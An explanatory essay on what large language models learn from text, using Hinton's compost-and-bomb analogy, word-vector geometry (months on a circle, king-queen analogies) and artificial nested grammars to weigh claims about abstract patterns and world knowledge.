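# What large language models learn from text: abstract patterns, world knowledge and analogy

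## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Researchers disagree about what the network learns from this training. On one view, it learns patterns among patterns and whatever facts about the world the text reveals, and it can then draw analogies between subjects that look nothing alike. On other views, it learns something much shallower, roughly which words tend to go together.

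Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds the first view. In the transcript of an October 2023 panel at MIT (Center for Brains, Minds and Machines [CBMM], 2023), he describes asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb. Most people, he says, answer "nothing". GPT-4 first noted the difference in energy scale, then explained that both involve a chain reaction, in which the energy already released makes more come out faster. In a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he explains more fully that a hotter heap generates heat faster and a bomb with more free neutrons produces neutrons faster.

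GPT-4's answer is good, but the model need not have worked any of it out. Two years earlier, *Spontaneous Combustion In Composting* (Coker, 2021), a trade article about fires at composting sites, had already called the self-heating of a pile a chain reaction. It also gave the rule of thumb that the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C, so a pile at 100°C releases heat about 16 times as fast as one at 60°C. The article doesn't mention bombs, but nearly every account of the atom bomb mentions a chain reaction. A model that had learned only which phrases appear near "compost" and near "atom bomb" could therefore produce the shared phrase without understanding the feedback behind it. Popular science writers have also long compared compost with nuclear energy, often pointing out that the core of the sun gives off about as much heat per cubic metre as an active heap. Someone may even have already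 written down the whole comparison between compost and an atom bomb.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4's answers against its training text, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of how the company built the training data. Answers from fully open models can be partly checked. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds, within seconds, every stretch of a model's answer that appears word for word in the training text. The tool would miss a paraphrase, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a list of matches doesn't explain how the model combined several sources into one answer.

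*On the similarities between a kumquat and a MiG* (2024), a sceptical blog post, argues that Hinton had done the hard part by coming up with a good analogy, and that justifying one is easy. The blogger gave ChatGPT ten pairs, including a kitten and a bicycle, and a helicopter and a Beethoven sonata, and it explained them all. The test was a little unfair, since the prompt told ChatGPT not to worry about plausibility and just to find analogous features. Still, ChatGPT's ability to explain every pair makes a fluent explanation weak evidence. The explanations do differ in kind. For the kitten and the bicycle, ChatGPT listed loose attributes such as playfulness and independence, whereas GPT-4 named one mechanism that operates in both the heap and the bomb.

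### How a model predicts the next token

A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose design is public, uses 1,600 numbers per token, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2, and each layer updates every vector. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular text are its activations.

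Language models use attention to take context into account. In "she rowed back to the bank", the vector for "bank" starts out the same as it would in a text about loans. A component called an attention head compares it with the vectors of the earlier tokens, gives each a weight (the weights add up to 1), and mixes in information from the heavily weighted ones, here perhaps "rowed". The vector can then represent a riverside. The rest of the layer transforms each token's vector separately. Because each layer works on the output of the layer below, later layers can pick up regularities in what earlier ones produced. This makes "patterns among patterns" possible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that any given model learns them.

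At the top, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the penalty. A probability of 0.05 would add about 3. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (GPT-2 has 1.5 billion) slightly to reduce the total penalty across the whole body of text. Nobody programs in grammar or geography, so the network contains them only to the extent that learning them lowered the penalty.

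Engineers call this stage pretraining. Companies then fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples and on human feedback, but OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results seemed to come mostly from pretraining: on multiple-choice questions the model did equally well on average before and after the human-feedback stage. So it makes sense to ask what prediction by itself can teach. (GPT-4 is not a perfectly clean case of learning from text, since it accepts images too.)

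Hinton thinks the task of predicting the next token is enough to show that language models understand text. In the Sana interview, he says that old-fashioned autocomplete stored triples of words and counted how often each third word followed a given pair. But when the prompt is a question, the next token is the first word of the answer, and he argues that a model has to understand the question to predict that word.

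Good prediction alone doesn't show that a network has learned a model of the world, because training rewards good predictions however the network arrives at them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table. It would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. A language model can't rely on such a table, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, and no network could store more than a tiny fraction of them. It has to use a more compact method, and the dispute is about how much more compact that method is.

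### Patterns of patterns

The phrase is easier to assess as a series of levels. The lowest level is a word, such as "compost", a recurring string with typical neighbouring words.

A template with slots is the next level of abstraction. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) borrow the linguist Adele Goldberg's idea that a language consists of patterns ranging from very specific to very general. One of their examples is "to jog ___ memory", where the blank takes "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". A learner must already have sorted words into kinds to use the template properly, so the template is a pattern built on other patterns.

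Relations are the next level of abstraction. Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan, and English can express this relation, capital-of, in dozens of ways, from "the capital of Japan" to a news report that uses "Tokyo" to mean the Japanese government. These expressions share the relation but not a common template.

The top rung is a likeness between two whole systems of relations:

| Role | Compost heap | Atom bomb |
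|---|---|---|
| What the process releases | Heat | Neutrons |
| What the release does | Speeds up the reactions that make heat | Splits more nuclei, which release more neutrons |
| What holds it back | Evaporation, air flow, turning the pile | Neutrons that escape without splitting anything |
| When it runs away | Heat builds up faster than it leaves | Each split leads, on average, to more than one further split |

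An analogy here means a mapping between two domains that matches things by their role in a set of relations, not by their surface likeness. Heat is nothing like a neutron, and the two match only because they play the same role in their own systems. Such a mapping lets you make predictions. If you know that a small lump of uranium can't explode because too many neutrons escape through its surface, you can guess that a small heap stays cooler than a big one. Comparing the kitten with the bicycle supports no such prediction.

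The analogy also has limits. Living plant cells heat a pile only until the temperature kills them, which by Coker's figures happens between 25°C and 50°C. Unlike a bomb, the pile then needs other processes, such as the oxidation of plant oils, to take over before it can catch fire. Asking GPT-4 where the analogy fails would have been a harder test than the question Hinton reports.

### The three parts of the claim

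The claim has three parts. Models learn layered abstract structure, they hold knowledge of the world as far as text reveals it, and the combination lets them draw analogies between distant subjects.

A model can have some of these without the others. It might write grammatically flawless sentences about capitals but get the capitals wrong. Or it might get every capital right by memorising each one separately, with nothing shared between the entries. To connect compost to bombs by inference, it needs the facts about both and a representation of a self-feeding process general enough to cover them.

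Hinton expects all three because of compression. He says models look for common structure because it lets them encode things more efficiently. Roughly, a model would store the idea of "a process that speeds itself up" once, then store how compost heaps and bombs each fit it. He concludes that a model's weights must already contain hundreds of analogies that no person has noticed. The compost answer doesn't establish this, because a model could equally store information about compost and bombs separately, find the match only when a prompt mentions both, and give the same answer.

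The second part of the claim is often described with the term "world model", which causes confusion because it has two meanings. In robotics and game-playing, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), a world model predicts how an environment will change and how that change depends on an agent's actions. In the weaker sense used here, a world model is an internal representation whose parts and relations match those of the situation described, and which the language model uses to produce its output.

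Li and colleagues make this precise. Suppose a story in which someone's keys end up in a drawer. Call the situation $w$, the text that reports it $\alpha(w)$, and the activations that the first part of the network computes from the text $f_1(\alpha(w))$. Let $\varphi(w)$ be the plain fact of interest, the location of the keys. The activations contain a world model, in this small respect, if some simple function $g$ recovers the fact from them across many such stories:

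$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

The function $g$ must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could work out the location itself, even if the network had not. In practice $g$ is usually linear, and researchers call it a probe. Li and colleagues add that the network has *learned* the world model only if no equally simple function could have read the fact straight from the input. This condition is stricter than it looks, since counts of which words occur together already contain some geographic information. To test whether the model uses the fact, researchers can change the activations so that the probe outputs "pocket" and see whether the model goes on to write about a pocket.

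### Rival readings

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that a language model stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and that people then read meaning into the result. The first claim here is that the model works by recombining forms. The second is that text alone cannot supply meaning, however sophisticated the recombination. Finding abstract patterns inside a model would not by itself refute the second claim.

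In a 2023 *New Yorker* article, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. The JPEG format shrinks a picture by discarding detail, and software fills in something plausible when it displays the picture. In this comparison, a model is a lossy copy of its training text, and its fluent errors are compression artefacts. Chiang and Hinton agree that models compress text, but Chiang thinks they retain an approximation of it, while Hinton thinks they retain its underlying structure.

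Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, a psychologist and a Google researcher, accept that models match patterns but object to the word "merely". Their evidence is that models can often recover the gist of a passage after someone has replaced most of its content words with nonsense. A database can't look up a word that nobody has used before. They also answer Chiang with his own image of blur. Reading a blurred word requires having learned what words look like, and they argue that models have learned the patterns that let them remove the blur. They say people reason by matching patterns too, since adults who can define an even number correctly still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one. This last step is the weakest, because people and models can both make graded, context-dependent errors without those errors having the same source. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas themselves say that they don't know why models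 beat people at the nonsense passages.

All sides accept that models extract statistical patterns from text, and the disagreement is smaller than the slogans make it look. They disagree about how abstract the patterns get and whether they amount to knowledge of anything, and experiments can address both questions. They also disagree about whether such knowledge could ever count as meaning, which experiments can only partly address.

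### What each kind of evidence can show

During a discussion at the MIT panel of whether models are creative, David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, asked how anyone would benchmark creativity. That is also the right question to ask about analogies, and no single method answers it.

Mathematical theory can prove that if text has a certain structure, a network that predicts the text well will represent that structure. Real text breaks the assumptions behind such proofs, so they show that a network can learn the structure and why, but not that GPT-4 has learned it.

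Experiments with artificial data address the recall problem because the researcher writes the rules that generate the training text and so knows exactly what the model has and hasn't met. For the compost case, the researcher would invent two processes with the same hidden structure, describe them in separate documents, never mention them together, and then ask the model what they have in common. The model couldn't have copied a correct answer from its training text. However, the models in these experiments are usually small and their data is far tidier than the web, so the results may not carry over to large models trained on web text.

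Researchers can study how a trained model produces its outputs by inspecting its internals. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, and an intervention can show that the model uses it. Neither method shows how the information got there or what else in the network contributes to the same output.

Behavioural tests give the same problems to models and to people, and they work even on commercial systems whose internal workings are secret. But models and people can get the same score in different ways, and the problems may have been in the model's training data. To account for such overlap in GPT-4's exams, OpenAI removed the questions it found in the training data, scored the model again, and reported the lower of the two scores. This method works for questions with fixed wording but is much harder to apply to analogies, because the same analogy can be worded in many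 ways.

The simplest tests measure knowledge by asking a model for thousands of facts and counting its correct answers, especially on subjects the training text rarely covers. They show how much a model can report about the world and where its gaps are, but not how it stores that knowledge. A model that names every country's capital correctly may have learned one relation between countries and capitals, or about two hundred separate facts.

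## How word statistics can carry the structure of the world

Hinton's argument from compression has an exact version. Suppose you want to send someone a text in as few bits as possible, and you both have a copy of the same predictive model. A good code uses fewer bits for tokens that the model gives a higher probability. The ideal length for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 0.5 needs 1 bit and one with probability 0.05 needs about 4.3. The total for the text equals the training penalty $L$, apart from the constant factor that converts natural logarithms to base 2, so lowering $L$ shortens the code proportionally.

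A model can encode text in fewer bits by inferring a latent variable, an unstated quantity that affects which words appear. Imagine a collection of articles, half set in winter and half in summer. Each contains 20 seasonal words, such as "snow" or "beach", and nine out of ten of these match the article's season. Across the whole collection, half the seasonal words are wintry, so a model that treats each word separately needs 1 bit per word to encode which kind comes next, or 20 bits per article. A model given the season needs only 0.47 bits per word on average, or 9.4 bits per article. A model that isn't given the season can start at even odds and update after every seasonal word, which adds at most 1 bit per article. Inferring the season therefore nearly halves the number of bits, even if no article mentions the season.

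This arithmetic shows that finding the season would improve the network's predictions, but not that training will find it or that the network will represent it in a recognisable form.

Henry Conklin, a Princeton researcher, thinks lack of space pushes models towards such structure. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, points out that the training text runs to tens of terabytes while the finished model takes up gigabytes, so most of the detail has to go. Training keeps whatever helps to predict the next token. He argues that words and facts with similar predictive roles therefore end up close together inside the model, which lets it handle prompts it has never met. Ted Chiang's blurry JPEG is the same picture with the opposite moral. (The code in the first paragraph is lossless, because the sender also transmits the surprises. The model's weights by themselves are the lossy part.)

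"Close together" is vague, though. For one simple kind of language model, mathematicians can work out the whole arrangement from the text's statistics.

### From counts to vectors

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from counts of which words appear near it. The word "bank" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Programs such as word2vec (2013) produce these vectors by aligning those of words that often appear together and pushing the others apart.

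Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table with one row and one column for every word. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together in a short window of text, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the probabilities of each word on its own. The table's entries are

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

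If the two words appeared independently of each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$ and the score would be 0. Pairs that appear together more often than chance score above 0, up to a limit of 2, and pairs that never appear together score −2.

An older measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, which is close to $M^\star$ unless the association is strong. A pair that appears twice as often as chance scores 0.67 on $M^\star$ and 0.69 on the older measure. At ten times chance, the scores are 1.64 and 2.30. For pairs that never appear together, pointwise mutual information is minus infinity, so rare pairs have too much influence on a least-squares fit. $M^\star$ avoids this problem because it never falls below −2.

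The vectors have to reproduce this table. Multiplying two words' vectors together, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results should give roughly the pair's score. With 25,000 words and perhaps a thousand numbers per word, the fit can't be perfect, and the best approximation uses the table's largest eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern that assigns a number to every word and that keeps its shape when you multiply it by the table. Only its size changes, by a factor called the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is word $i$'s value in the $\mu$-th largest pattern, its $\mu$-th coordinate is

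$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would reproduce pointwise mutual information exactly if its vectors were long enough, but in practice they never are. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out what word2vec learns with shorter vectors. Their proof covers a simplified version with an approximate loss and a particular weighting of word pairs. This version learns the eigenmodes one after another, largest first. When trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, it learned much the same vectors as the real word2vec, and the largest eigenmodes corresponded to recognisable topics.

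### Twelve months on a circle

The months of the year are a small enough example to work by hand. Suppose each month scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours (December and January count as neighbours) and 0 with the other nine. These scores are made up to keep the sums short. If the months are numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December, month $m$ can be given the value $\cos(2\pi m/12)$. January gets 1, February 0.866, March 0.5 and April 0. The values fall to −1 in July and then rise again.

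Multiplying this pattern by the table replaces each month's value with that value plus half of each neighbour's. January becomes 1 + 0.433 + 0.433 = 1.866. February becomes 0.866 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.616, which is 1.866 times its old value. The same factor works for all twelve months, so the pattern is an eigenmode with eigenvalue 1.866. Waves that complete $n$ cycles in a year work too, because

$$\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi n(m-1)}{12} + \tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi n(m+1)}{12} = \cos\frac{\pi n}{6}\,\cos\frac{2\pi n m}{12}$$

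Each month's own value contributes the 1, so the eigenvalues are $\lambda_n = 1 + \cos(\pi n/6)$:

| Cycles per year ($n$) | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.866 | 2 (cosine and sine) |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

The constant pattern gives every month the same value, so it doesn't distinguish them, and researchers remove it by subtracting the average. The largest remaining patterns are the cosine and sine that complete one cycle a year. With only those two, each month's position is proportional to $(\cos(2\pi m/12), \sin(2\pi m/12))$, where $m$ is the number of months after January. January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The months form a circle in calendar order, 30° apart. The circle closes only because December and January score like any other pair of neighbours.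 Adding a coordinate from the next pair of patterns, which completes two cycles a year, bends the circle into a saddle like a Pringle crisp, a shape that researchers had already seen inside language models.

If the score for two months depends only on the gap between them, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry, the eigenmodes are always the same waves. Changing the scores while keeping this symmetry changes only the eigenvalues. In Wikipedia, the scores fall roughly exponentially as the gap grows, so the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue.

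Real text has this symmetry only approximately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured it in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens, after separating the month of May from the verb "may". They replaced each pair's score with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original scores (R² = 0.87). The median step from one month to the next was 31° in the leading plane of the resulting vectors (predicted 30°) and 66° in the next plane (predicted 60°).

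### Years, maps and straight-line readouts

Years differ from months because they don't wrap around. For a line of years whose scores fall off exponentially with the gap, Karkada and colleagues prove that the eigenmodes are still waves, though they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the line. The slowest wave runs from low at one end of history to high at the other. The next has its high points at both ends and its low point in the middle (or the reverse). Plotted against each other, they trace a horseshoe. A wave with frequency $k_n$ has the size

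$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the scores fall off. Faster waves are smaller and show up as ripples along the curve. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow these predicted curves closely, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years stop behaving like any others.

The waves also explain how a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of coordinates, manages to recover a date. Scale a timeline so that position $x$ runs from −1 to 1. Then a standard formula builds $x$ out of waves:

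$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variation in position, the first three for 83%, and the first ten for 94%. A probe that uses a few slow waves can therefore place a year roughly, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. Karkada and colleagues prove a version of this for regular grids that wrap around at the edges. If the probe has $r$ coordinates and the grid has $D$ dimensions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$. Halving the squared error takes twice as many coordinates on a timeline ($D = 1$) and four times as many on a map ($D = 2$). Probes on the Wikipedia vectors for 1900 to 2020 improved at about the predicted rate.

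Similar reasoning applies to cities, although the proof doesn't strictly cover them because they don't sit on a regular grid. If closer places appear together more often, the largest patterns vary slowly across the map. Latitude and longitude do too, so a weighted sum of a few patterns can approximate them. Karkada and colleagues checked the patterns for the 48 contiguous US states. They assumed that a pair's score depended only on the distance between the states' centres, computed the patterns (eigenmodes) numerically, and found similar ones in the Wikipedia word vectors.

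Counts of word pairs contain a rough map of the United States, so a learner that has never seen a map can get some geography from text. This also means that when a probe recovers coordinates from a large language model, the resulting map may reflect nothing more sophisticated than those counts.

### The circle survives without the months' own counts

In the explanation so far, the months form a circle because of how often they appear with one another. To test whether those counts are necessary, Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia table for 25,000 words and set each month-to-month entry to the value it would have if the months appeared independently. This made $M^\star$ 0 for every pair of months and left the months' counts with all other words unchanged. The change is milder than their abstract suggests, which describes it as removing every sentence in which two months appear together.

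The new month vectors still formed a circle, with the months in the right order. Multiplying these vectors together even produced scores close to the ones the researchers had deleted.

The circle remains because the words that appear with each month also vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The vectors for December and January must both match "ski" and mismatch "beach", and with only 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words, they end up pointing in similar directions. With 25,000 coordinates, the vectors could reproduce the edited table exactly, including its zeros, and the circle would disappear.

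Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a latent variable $t$, the time of year. Each word $i$ has its own peak season $t_i$, and its probability rises near that peak:

$$P(i\mid t) = P_i\,[\,1 + g(t-t_i)\,]$$

where $g$ is a bump that averages to zero over the year. Suppose that, within any given season, words appear independently of one another. Averaging over the year then gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[\,1+K(t_i-t_j)\,]$$

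where $K$ depends only on how far apart the two peaks are. The translation symmetry, which was an assumption before, now follows from a shared cause. The model also explains the robustness. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month-to-month scores changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries however large the vocabulary is.

They tested this by building vectors from a tiny table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-to-month scores set to zero. The months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. This control makes the seasonal explanation much more convincing, because a quirk of the method would have produced the circle with any extra words.

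Two words can get similar vectors without ever appearing together, if they appear near similar words. A model could therefore connect two subjects, such as the compost heap and the bomb, even if no document had connected them before. But the similarity would show only that the subjects are related, not which part of one corresponds to which part of the other.

### King, queen, man, woman

Word vectors capture some correspondences. For example, if you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen". The four vectors roughly form a parallelogram. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proves that such relations hold between word vectors up to explicit error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation of the parallelogram.

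Suppose two attributes determine which words these four keep company with. Let $r$ be +1 for a royal word and −1 for a commoner, and let $g$ be +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If each attribute affects a word's company independently of the other, the effects multiply:

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = (1+s_r\,r_ir_j)(1+s_g\,g_ig_j)$$

The strengths $s_r$ and $s_g$ lie between 0 and 1. If $s_r$ is 0.6 for royalty and $s_g$ is 0.2 for gender, "king" and "queen" appear together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as they would by chance, and "king" and "woman" only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times as often.

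Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since $r_ir_j$ and $g_ig_j$ can only be +1 or −1, the sum has a simple form:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = c + \gamma_r\, r_ir_j + \gamma_g\, g_ig_j, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

Apart from the constant $c$, this is what you get by multiplying together vectors of the form $(\sqrt{\gamma_r}\,r,\ \sqrt{\gamma_g}\,g)$. With the strengths above, the vectors are:

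| Word | Royalty coordinate | Gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.83 | −0.45 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.45 |
| king | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.45 |

"King" minus "man" is (1.66, 0), and adding "woman" gives (0.83, 0.45), which is exactly the vector for "queen". The subtraction removes maleness and leaves the change from commoner to royal. Both coordinates are necessary, because "king" and "queen" would have the same vector if it encoded only royalty.

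The parallelogram also depends on taking the logarithm. Without it, multiplying out the original product leaves an extra term, $s_rs_g(r_ig_i)(r_jg_j)$, which adds a third coordinate proportional to $r \times g$. Ignoring scale, this coordinate is −1 for "king", +1 for "man" and −1 for "woman", so "king" − "man" + "woman" gives −3, while "queen" has +1. Very short vectors may leave this coordinate out, but longer ones include it. On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the logarithm did better on a standard set of 19,544 analogies, and that their accuracy levelled off as the vectors got longer.

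Unlike in the model, most combinations of attributes in a real vocabulary have no word, and the attributes aren't fully independent. In a simulated vocabulary with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the words, added random noise to the counts, and still got excellent accuracy. They also deleted the direct counts between matching pairs in the Wikipedia table and lost very little accuracy. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues had found something similar in 2020 after removing such pairs from the text. As with the months, the structure survives because "king" and "queen" each appear with thousands of other words that carry information about royalty and gender. The model doesn't fit words with several senses, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in a hierarchy.

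The derivation covers relations such as gender or capital-of, as long as they affect many pairs of words in the same way. It doesn't obviously extend to the heap and the bomb. "Heat" and "neutrons" play the same role in those two systems, but "heat" also appears in recipes and weather reports, and no single attribute of the word marks it as what a runaway process releases. Heat has that role within a particular system, and a table of word pairs has no entries for systems.

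### Other symmetries

In October 2026 Storan and colleagues extended the months result to any symmetry that forms a group, which is a set of moves that you can combine and undo. For the months, the moves shift the calendar by some number of months. If the scores for a family of words stay the same under every move, the moves determine which patterns can appear in the word vectors. Those patterns come from the group's simplest building blocks, called irreducible representations, and the text determines only how large each one is. For the months, the building blocks are the waves worked out above.

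Storan and colleagues tested the theory on music. Transposing a chord shifts all its notes by the same interval, and inversion swaps major chords with minor ones. Together these operations connect all 24 major and minor triads. The full table of chord statistics from 371 Bach chorales has 300 free numbers. A perfectly symmetric table with only 19 fit it with an R² of 0.82, and all 2,000 random relabellings of the chords fit much worse. The leading plane of the chord vectors arranged the chords in the circle of fifths, which musicians use to show how keys are related. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual chord vectors was 0.98 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

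The evidence for stars is weaker. If mentions of two stars depend only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a globe. Storan and colleagues found them in activations from Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. Averaging over pairs at similar angles gave an R² of only 0.49, so about half of the variation came from something else. They then looked for the same structure in text. A Wikipedia sample showed almost no link between star names' scores and their positions, and only 4 of 24 astronomy books showed a significant one. In those four, the average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled stars. They chose these books because the scores tracked positions in the sky, so finding a sphere there is weaker evidence than finding one in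 ordinary text. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as clear as the language model's. A large model may well have been trained on that much stargazing text, but nobody has checked.

### From word vectors to large models

These proofs concern word vectors and counts of word pairs. The evidence that they also describe large language models comes from comparing the shapes they predict with those found in the models' activations. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations. The activations for months formed a circle and those for years formed an open, rippled curve, much as the theory predicts.

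Some details of the match depend on things the theory leaves out. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had unusually similar activations. For the US states, the largest pattern in its activations mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from shorter ones, and the researchers set it aside before comparing the rest. Gemma could also use context to place an ambiguous word, which a static vector can't do. Given only the word "May", its activations stayed off the circle in every layer, but when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, they moved toward the circle over successive layers.

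A matching shape doesn't establish what produced it, either. Training might produce a circle of months because that layout is convenient for working out which month comes five months after November, even if the pair counts were less regular. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learned pairwise correlations before more complicated ones, which makes a statistical origin plausible. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses next-token prediction itself, which brings the mathematics closer to real models, and again traces concepts to the main patterns in the training data's statistics. But it uses a highly simplified network, and its exact account of training replaces the usual logarithmic loss with a squared error.

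The larger limitation is that word-pair counts are identical for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", since the same words appear near each other in both. A model that predicts text well has to track who did what to whom, often across nested clauses, and none of the results about word vectors explain how it could learn to do that.

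## Models trained on artificial nested grammars

In "the dog that the man fed barked", the dog barked, although "man" is closer to the verb. To see this, a reader has to treat "the dog that the man fed" as one unit with a smaller unit inside it. Linguists describe such nesting with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of others. A sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase becomes "the man" or a noun phrase followed by a clause, and so on until only words are left. "Context-free" means a rule applies to its symbol whatever surrounds it. Because a noun phrase can contain another noun phrase, a handful of rules can produce sentences nested to any depth.

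Grammatical symbols such as "noun phrase" never appear in the text, so a model has to infer them from the words. It is hard to check whether a model has done this for English, because linguists disagree about the rules of English. Researchers therefore train models on text generated from a grammar of their own.

### A small grammar by hand

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced a family of such grammars, called the random hierarchy model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Here "model" means a recipe for generating data, not a language model. Each symbol can expand into any of several interchangeable groups of symbols on the level below. The researchers draw the rules at random, but no two symbols can share an expansion.

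A small version might have three levels of rules and four symbols on each level, with two possible expansions per symbol, each a pair of symbols from the next level. For example, A can become EG, E can become KL, and G can become II. On the lowest level, K can become "ab", L can become "dd", and I can become either "ca" or "bd". A can then produce the string "abddcabd".

This grammar has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 rules. Generating a string means choosing one of four top symbols, then choosing between two expansions 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 times, so there are 4 × 2⁷ = 512 possible strings. A learner could store all 512, but the 24 rules take much less space. With two more levels, the grammar would have 40 rules and about 8.6 billion strings.

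Hinton's compression argument therefore applies very strongly to nested text, provided that training finds the rules.

### How much text each level takes

A learner can find the hidden symbols by noticing which strings are interchangeable. Since "ca" and "bd" both come from I, the rest of the string has the same probabilities whichever one appears. The learner can therefore group them by the contexts they appear in, much as word vectors group words related to winter. It can then treat both as I and look for interchangeable pairs one level up.

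The difficulty is that tokens far apart in the tree are only weakly correlated, and in a small sample chance fluctuations hide weak correlations. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated how many strings a learner needs before the correlations at each level stand out. Their task was to predict the last token of a string from the others. For a grammar of pairs with $v$ symbols per level and $m$ expansions per symbol, level $\ell$ needs about

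$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-m/v}$$

strings. The numerator counts the ways to produce two tokens whose nearest shared ancestor is $\ell$ levels up. The ancestor can be any of $v$ symbols and can expand in $m$ ways, and each further level adds $m$ ways on each of the two branches. Every extra level therefore costs $m^2$ times as much text as the one before.

One of their grammars had 32 symbols per level, 8 expansions per symbol and 3 levels. It has 768 rules and 67 million possible strings, and the formula gives these thresholds:

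| Level | Tokens that become useful | Strings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nearest one | About 340 |
| 2 | The nearest three | About 22,000 |
| 3 | All seven | About 1.4 million |

The formula predicts only the scale of each threshold. Still, the third is only about 2% of the possible strings. Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers, the attention-based networks used in GPT-2 and its successors, and found that the networks' predictions improved in steps at roughly these sizes. The networks learned to use the neighbouring token first and more distant ones later. When they shortened the context to exclude the distant tokens, the later steps disappeared.

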